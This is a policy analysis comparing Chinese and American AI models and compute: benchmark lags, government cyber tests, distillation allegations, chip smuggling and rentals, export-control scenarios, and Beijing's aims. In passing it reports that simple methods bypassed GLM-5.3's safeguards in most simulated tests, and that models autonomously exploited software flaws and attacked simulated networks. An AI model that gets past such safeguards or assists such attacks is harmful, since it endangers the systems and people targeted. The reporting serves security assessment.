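Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method similar to CAISI's. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to that average.

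Epoch's later figure of four months is the average gap since January 2026 between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. This is close to the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. The figure leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, but that model scored slightly below the best open Chinese one, so including it would have made little difference.

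The estimates of four and eight months differ partly because analysts convert scores into time in different ways. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out eight months after an American model that scored slightly lower and five months after one that scored slightly higher, and a headline could fairly report either gap.

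All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. An official who wants to know when China will match today's best American model needs a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) made both kinds of estimate after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The analyst used early results to calculate a preliminary score for K3 on Epoch's index and estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The analyst also expected Chinese models to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced.

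The forward gap is about twice as long because Mythos Preview was a large jump, and on this index American models have been improving faster than Chinese ones. It is also less certain, since it depends on recent trends continuing. The analyst estimates it at about nine to 14 months. The forward gap is more relevant to a decision about chips that will train models next year.

The estimated gap also depends on the index used. Using the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. That index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, areas where Chinese developers have concentrated. In the same week, Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which put it more than seven months behind on that measure.

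### How the gap differs by field

Chinese models have usually been closest to American ones on questions with short, checkable answers, and further behind on long tasks that a model must complete by itself. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5, and 40 per cent on a set of cyber challenges, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5.

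Software engineering may no longer fit this pattern. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult programming projects. GLM-5.2 had ranked fifth. This is one test with one set of tools, but it is better evidence than Z.ai's own scores because outsiders ran it.

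The evidence is best for cyber capability, because two governments test it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI examined Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of how far models could exploit each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

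The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, only a month older than Kimi K3, had reached step 11. The two institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer may not be able to get the same results from those models.

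Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Even at Kimi K3's success rate, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if attempts are independent. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and repeated attempts on a real one would be more likely to raise an alarm.

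The UK institute AISI also found a larger gap on longer tasks in a separate study of open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, though AISI had fewer networks to test and considered that evidence weaker. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the American models of similar ability, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with the Chinese model.

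Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in absolute terms in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had already published its own assessment on September 17. Anthropic's researchers quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

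Two independent groups give a more moderate picture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

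GLM-5.3 is therefore well behind the best American models. It is still capable enough to be dangerous, because criminals can download it and it already has the abilities that alarmed experts in April.

### Unreleased models and chosen tests

Public comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so comparisons of the models on sale that spring left out the strongest American one.

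Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them. The public gap differs from the true one if one side waits longer to release its models. If American companies release a model three months after finishing it and Chinese companies wait one month, the true gap is two months longer than the public one. The analyst scaling01 thinks American companies do wait longer, because they test more thoroughly for safety and are unsure which releases the law allows. This is plausible, but scaling01's claims about what the companies were holding back in July were partly guesswork.

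Developers' own tests usually make their models look better. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills or the hardest mathematics. American companies also choose which results to publish, so the safest comparison uses tests that neither side picked.

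Independent testers can make the opposite mistake and underrate a model they don't know how to run well. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. The UK institute says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. These errors are small compared with the six-month difference between DeepSeek's estimate of the lag and CAISI's.

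### Distillation

Distillation raises a different problem, because even accurate scores don't show how well a Chinese developer would do without American models to learn from.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has since said several times that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 argued that models made this way don't match the originals but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". In July, American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation for Kimi K3.

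China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is common in both countries. That is true of the method in general, since companies often train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones, but it doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies used American models without permission.

One of the weaker accusations came in June, when researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to learn much from it. Distillation of GPT-5.5 is more plausible because that model had been available for almost eight weeks.

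If the White House is right that distilled models only appear to match the originals, they should do well on popular tests and worse on unpublished ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but scored 42 per cent on PortBench to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent. These results don't prove the claim, because a developer that trained its model to do well on popular tests would get the same pattern without distillation.

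Some evidence also goes against the claim. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a blog post, describes a private test in which models had to find and exploit flaws that the blog's researchers had already discovered, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, outperformed it on this test. If the allegation is true, a distilled model can surpass its source in at least one field. But GLM-5.1 scored lower overall on Epoch AI's index, with 149.9 against 155.3 for Opus 4.6, which is closer to what the White House described.

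The more Chinese developers depend on distillation, the faster they would fall behind without it. Suppose they are holding steady at seven months behind American developers, and a fifth of their progress comes from distillation. If they lost that fifth and couldn't replace it, they would make only 9.6 months of progress a year. The gap would grow by 2.4 months a year, reaching about 12 months after two years. If distillation supplied three fifths of their progress, the gap would double to about 14 months in the first year.

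Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share. scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but followers also learn from seeing which approaches work, and Chinese developers may have trained for the skills the index measures. Because scaling01 looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, the comparison also exaggerates the country's overall progress.

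GLM-5.3 offers some evidence that Chinese developers can approach the capabilities of American models without copying them. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model was approaching Mythos Preview in those tests by September. Z.ai would have found it hard to train on Mythos Preview's outputs because Anthropic had restricted access to it. This isn't conclusive, because Z.ai might instead have trained on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June and which is almost as capable overall. The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese model matched an American one before the American company had released anything comparable to the public.

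## How much computing power China can get

Chinese developers get compute from chips made in China, legally imported American chips, smuggled chips, and remote access to chips abroad. Nobody publishes a complete count of any of these, so analysts estimate each separately. They convert the results into H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure a chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written in spring 2026, put China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, or about 14 per cent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

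| Source | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | Indictments, news reports, market listings |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data-centre projects, tender documents |
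| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The top of the estimated range for legal imports is only 1.4 times the bottom, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that publish their sales. For smuggling, the top is seven times the bottom. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI developers need and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author calls this method the less precise of the two and admits to much guesswork, so the match only weakly confirms the first estimate.

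The unit also doesn't reflect differences in usefulness. China bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. By contrast, the unit can overstate the usefulness of Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI thinks fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature.

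### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Compared with Epoch AI's estimates, Washington first put the company's output too low and then too high. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei's capacity for 2025 would be "at or below" 200,000 chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year.

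By contrast, the forecast behind the H200 decision, "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, was well above Epoch AI's figure for that year of 1.5 million Ascends of all types, including only about 430,000 910Cs. The low official figure came while Washington was defending its controls and the high one when it was about to loosen them, which is a reason to be wary of both. Kessler did at least warn against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

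Foreign parts may explain much of the first error. Kessler spoke of production capacity, which may have left out chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of Taiwanese and South Korean parts. If so, his estimate may have been more accurate than it looks beside the totals. But an official who wanted to know how many chips Chinese developers would have that year needed the total, including those chips.

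Independent estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council technology official, cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, when he told the Senate in June that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's range. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is rated at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's.

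A shortage of advanced chipmaking tools limits the speed of each Chinese chip. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC can with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. But Feith says China still buys enormous volumes of other chipmaking equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from American companies' foreign operations, so it can keep adding production lines.

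Yield, the share of chips that work, limits how many usable processors each factory can produce. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so larger chips are more likely to contain one. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two pieces of processor silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei reduced the size of each piece to about 400 square millimetres in its newer Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield. If a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 per cent of the larger pieces would have no defects (e^−1.33), compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones (e^−0.8).

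Even so, SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, and without it a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI therefore bases its 2026 estimate on how much memory Huawei can obtain. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead of HBM, so they are suited to processing a user's prompt but slow at generating the answer. The 430,000 910Cs use Huawei's remaining stockpile of Samsung memory and some that smugglers brought in during 2025. Another 80,000 chips use other smuggled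 HBM. Only 240,000, or 16 per cent of the total, use HBM made in China.

Even that last figure is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM from an unnamed source. Either Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese supply is too high or Huawei has an undisclosed supplier.

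Huawei's output could fall relative to Nvidia's once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Designing chips faster does little to relieve the memory shortage. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

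### American chips inside China

Analysts are least certain about the oldest legal imports. Before October 2022, Nvidia sold the same A100 chip everywhere, so analysts have to guess China's share of worldwide sales. Nvidia later made special versions for China, which are easier to trace. The H200 has added little so far. Feith said that none had arrived by April 2026, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimated in November that about 40,000 had entered mainland China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 40,000 of them would increase China's legal stock by less than a tenth.

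Estimates of chip smuggling start from the small part of the trade that outsiders can see. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS combined such evidence with news reports to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

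Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips diverted from legal supply chains provide China with 660,000 H100e, about a third of its total compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One adds up the diverted chips identified in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells.

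The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggled chips. Known allegations cover 300,000 H100e, so the total would be 375,000 if they were 80 per cent of it and 3 million if they were 10 per cent. Epoch AI's own range is lower because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

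A single case can change these estimates substantially. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. The charges led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, but the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers reaching China.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records provide a better check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

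*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses similar records to argue that smuggling is "undeniable" and that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The customs category it examines also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But it argues that the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, at an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, are far too expensive to be ordinary machines. These prices are good evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips, but they don't show exactly how many.

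The buyers are varied. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records to trace purchases by universities. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the description may be fair from Nvidia's point of view. But the same chips make up a third of China's compute, which is the figure American officials need.

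### Chips rented abroad

Remote access is probably China's largest source of compute. ChinaTalk estimated its size by adding up known projects, the biggest of which is a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then including an allowance for unreported ones. The estimate depends heavily on that allowance.

Other methods give only upper or lower bounds. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts the chips whose owners don't rent them out from the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. That leaves about 9 million that Chinese customers could in theory have rented, an upper bound nine times ChinaTalk's estimate. Confirmed deals give a lower bound. For example, Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 2.5 H100e per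 chip, that is 37,500 H100e, and about 27 such deals would match ChinaTalk's estimate.

Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips. ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, which is stronger evidence because it concerns what companies have done.

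Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad outright. Feith told the Senate that their subsidiaries in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere had apparently been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months through a gap in American rules. He said the gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing Biden's last chip rule without formally replacing it. The Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026 to close the gap.

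Washington was late to examine how much compute Chinese companies rent. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, reported a forecast that remote access would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all four sources together. The forecast predates the November rule on remote access, so it gives a rough idea of how much compute the rule could deny China if Washington enforces it well.

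### Megaspeed

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company registered in Singapore, of renting chips to Chinese customers and smuggling chips into China. According to reports that Grunewald collected, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal because neither Megaspeed nor a parent company had its headquarters in China. But its independence was doubtful. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

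The evidence of smuggling is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

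The dispute also affects national estimates, because the 50,000 missing chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, or two fifths of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

The Commerce Department didn't need proof of smuggling to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had taken place. An audit's failure to find 50,000 chips would probably have met that standard almost a year earlier, at least until Nvidia said it had found them.

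Nvidia's influence is one possible reason for the delay, since its top lawyer was reportedly in contact with the department. Rhodium Group also cites reports that Bessent and others had pressed Commerce to act.

Trade diplomacy is another possible explanation for Commerce's delay in listing Megaspeed. Commerce had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Feith says that the administration also shelved a rule covering subsidiaries of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Commerce might therefore have left Megaspeed alone even if Nvidia had done nothing. *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had also asked Commerce for the case so that it could pursue a criminal investigation. That request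 doesn't explain the delay well, because Commerce listed the company while the investigation was still going on.

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that American officials suspected a Megaspeed executive of spying for China and that Huang had had a personal relationship with her. Huang maintains that none of Megaspeed's chips are missing, and Elon Musk and David Sacks, who both advise Trump on technology, have cast doubt on the spying allegation. Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, which brought him back less than two weeks later.

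Commerce released the remote access rule on November 16. A week later it listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said it would deny them licences by default. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that the listing came hours after Huang's return. Nothing in the public record suggests that officials had learned much about the chips since the audit, so the scandal probably forced the decision. The listing restricts new purchases, but Megaspeed's customers had already had years to use its existing chips.

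### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios estimate how different US policies would affect these sources by 2030. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute.

The two policies are channelled access, under which Chinese companies rent American chips only through large American cloud providers, and strict enforcement, which includes withdrawing the H200 licences. Both require Washington to close the smuggling routes and the unregulated rental market.

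| American advantage | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese production | 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channelled access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The advantage under channelled access peaks in 2027. Strict enforcement raises that year's advantage from six times to 12 times, mostly by removing compute that Chinese companies would otherwise rent or import. By 2030 the main unknown is how fast Chinese factories can expand.

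If American compute in 2030 is set at 100 units in every scenario, Chinese firms would have 20 units with channelled access and slow production, and 33 with fast production. Under strict enforcement, they would have 6 units with slow production and 20 with fast. Fast production therefore adds about 14 units under either policy, and channelled access adds about the same at either production speed. The ratio of American to Chinese compute changes more under strict enforcement only because Chinese firms start with less.

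Epoch AI's figures on memory suggest that China's chip production will probably be slow, at least until 2028. Under that scenario, strict enforcement gives the United States its largest lead. But the lead depends on stopping smuggling as well as rentals, and the Megaspeed case is a discouraging precedent.

Early signs from the November rule are more encouraging for supporters of enforcement. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

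Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely end up between the two policies, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. China would then keep some of its rented compute while continuing to build a chip industry that doesn't need American suppliers.

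## What Beijing wants from AI

The importance of the compute gap depends on what China's leaders would do with more chips, and American analysts disagree about what those leaders want. Some believe Beijing wants to build superintelligence before the United States does. Others believe it wants higher productivity and stronger industry, and expects to get them by using AI throughout the economy. Others think it mainly wants to stop depending on American technology and to have foreigners depend on China's.

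Officials who believe Beijing is pursuing superintelligence have the most reason to deny China chips, because they fear a sudden and lasting Chinese advantage. If Beijing mainly wants AI to raise productivity, the same chips would mostly make China richer, which would also strengthen its armed forces, but slowly. If Beijing's priority is self-reliance, Washington has less influence than either side of the chip dispute assumes, because Beijing will keep replacing American chips whether or not it can buy them.

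### What each reading predicts

The readings differ most in what they imply about scarce resources.

| Reading | Who gets scarce chips | What happens to the best models | Treatment of American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | One or a few leading laboratories | Developers keep them secret | China takes all it can get |
| Productivity through wide use | Companies that run models for factories, hospitals and offices | Chinese firms get them cheaply and adapt them | China buys them where they are the better value |
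| Self-reliance and foreign dependence | Whoever will build on Chinese hardware | Foreigners use them on terms that Beijing controls | China gives them up early, even at a cost |

These aims are often compatible. A better Huawei chip could train a frontier model or run a factory's inspection system, and either way it would replace an import. Robots may also serve more than one aim. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to require interaction with the physical world. Many Americans expect it to come from software that rapidly improves itself. If the Chinese scientists are right, putting more robots in factories also moves China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not the government intends it.

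These aims sometimes conflict. An open-weight model helps Chinese manufacturers and attracts foreign users, but it gives American laboratories access to its parameters. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's but leaves Chinese developers with less compute. Beijing's choices in such cases are the best evidence of its priorities.

### How to infer aims from conduct

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to weigh this kind of evidence. The analyst starts with the odds between two readings, A and B, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

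new odds = old odds × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

Suppose an analyst thinks China is equally likely to be racing to superintelligence or seeking higher productivity from AI, so the odds are 1 to 1. A Chinese leader then calls AI a strategic technology. A government with either goal would say that nine times out of ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

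Suppose Beijing gives most of China's advanced chips to one laboratory, leaving too few for the companies that serve factories and hospitals. The analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a government racing to build superintelligence would do this, and a 10 per cent chance that one focused on productivity would. Because the first chance is four times the second, the analyst's probability that Beijing is racing rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

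Slogans are weak evidence of Beijing's aims because they take little effort, so governments with very different aims can all use them. An act that requires a large sacrifice is stronger evidence if only a government with a particular aim would make that sacrifice. China's power stations are enormously expensive, but they don't help show which of the three readings is right, because Beijing would want them in every case.

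Analysts can also count the same decision twice. Two independent acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would move even odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second act follows almost automatically from the first, the probability should stay close to 80 per cent. A third difficulty, especially important for China, is that a country that cannot buy enough chips will look uninterested in building huge clusters even if it badly wants them.

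### Money and compute

Beijing has refused American chips, first the H20 and then many of the H200s that Washington had licensed. Of its known decisions that involved a sacrifice, this is the most informative about what it wants from AI. A government that put superintelligence first would be unlikely to turn away compute while its developers were short of it.

If a government racing to advance AI would refuse Nvidia's chips one time in ten, and a government that put its own chip industry first would refuse them six times in ten, the refusal would shift even odds to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, in favour of the self-reliance reading. The main alternative explanation is that Beijing was holding out for better chips. If that raises a racing government's chance of refusing to three in ten, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The refusal was also a smaller sacrifice than it seems, since Chinese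 companies could still rent Nvidia's chips abroad.

Spending on chipmaking supports the same reading. Chan told the House select committee that China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" for a largely self-sufficient semiconductor supply chain, and that its current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led controls. The state also supports the development of etching, deposition and lithography tools, where Chinese suppliers are years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have little reason to fund equipment that may take a decade to yield results, unless it also wanted to protect itself in case it was wrong.

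Chinese companies' spending on AI is harder to interpret. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The gap fits the productivity reading, but Chan attributes much of it to export controls and a shortage of capital, so low spending may reflect only those constraints.

How China divides its compute is better evidence of what Beijing wants, because the division is a choice. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that his company had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录* (2026). That is roughly 0.7 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for the whole country. Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the compute.

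A state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have given its most famous laboratory more chips than Liang reported. He may have understated the number, since attention to his chips could bring trouble from Washington. ByteDance and Alibaba have much larger clusters, but they also use them to serve customers of their shopping, video and cloud businesses, and there is no visible sign of anything comparable to a national training project.

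State money has nevertheless begun to reach DeepSeek. Lin (2026) reports in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026, in its first round of outside funding. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, and the national AI industry fund invested alongside Tencent, JD.com, the battery maker CATL and others. The Chinese state now has a stake in a company that says it works only on AGI, but this is weak evidence of a race, because a government with any of the three aims might want part of its country's best-known AI company. The state has made larger commitments elsewhere. Chan notes that robots and other "embodied" AI are a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

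### The Manus case

In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the authorities investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left the country had broken export-control law. In June, Beijing tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

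The order cost Chinese founders and their backers a large sale, and others learned that moving to another country might not free them to sell to an American company. Some investors will now pay less for Chinese start-ups, or stay away. Beijing was evidently willing to accept these consequences to keep technology and engineers out of American hands.

The case is little evidence about Beijing's interest in superintelligence, however. Manus became known for an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and it relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. China would not have lost a frontier laboratory if Manus had been sold, but the sale would have shown other founders a way to develop a product with Chinese talent, leave China and sell to an American buyer. Under the self-reliance reading, Beijing would close that route even if the first company to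 take it was not technically important.

### Limits on exporting models

In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times carried an account of the talks from three people familiar with them. Officials discussed both closed and open models, including some not yet released. One source said officials also considered treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

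The talks fit the superintelligence reading better than anything Beijing had done before. But two of the sources attributed them to Chinese officials' more immediate fear that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. In June, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off its most advanced models. A Chinese government with no interest in superintelligence could have copied that policy simply because Washington had shown that such models were worth guarding.

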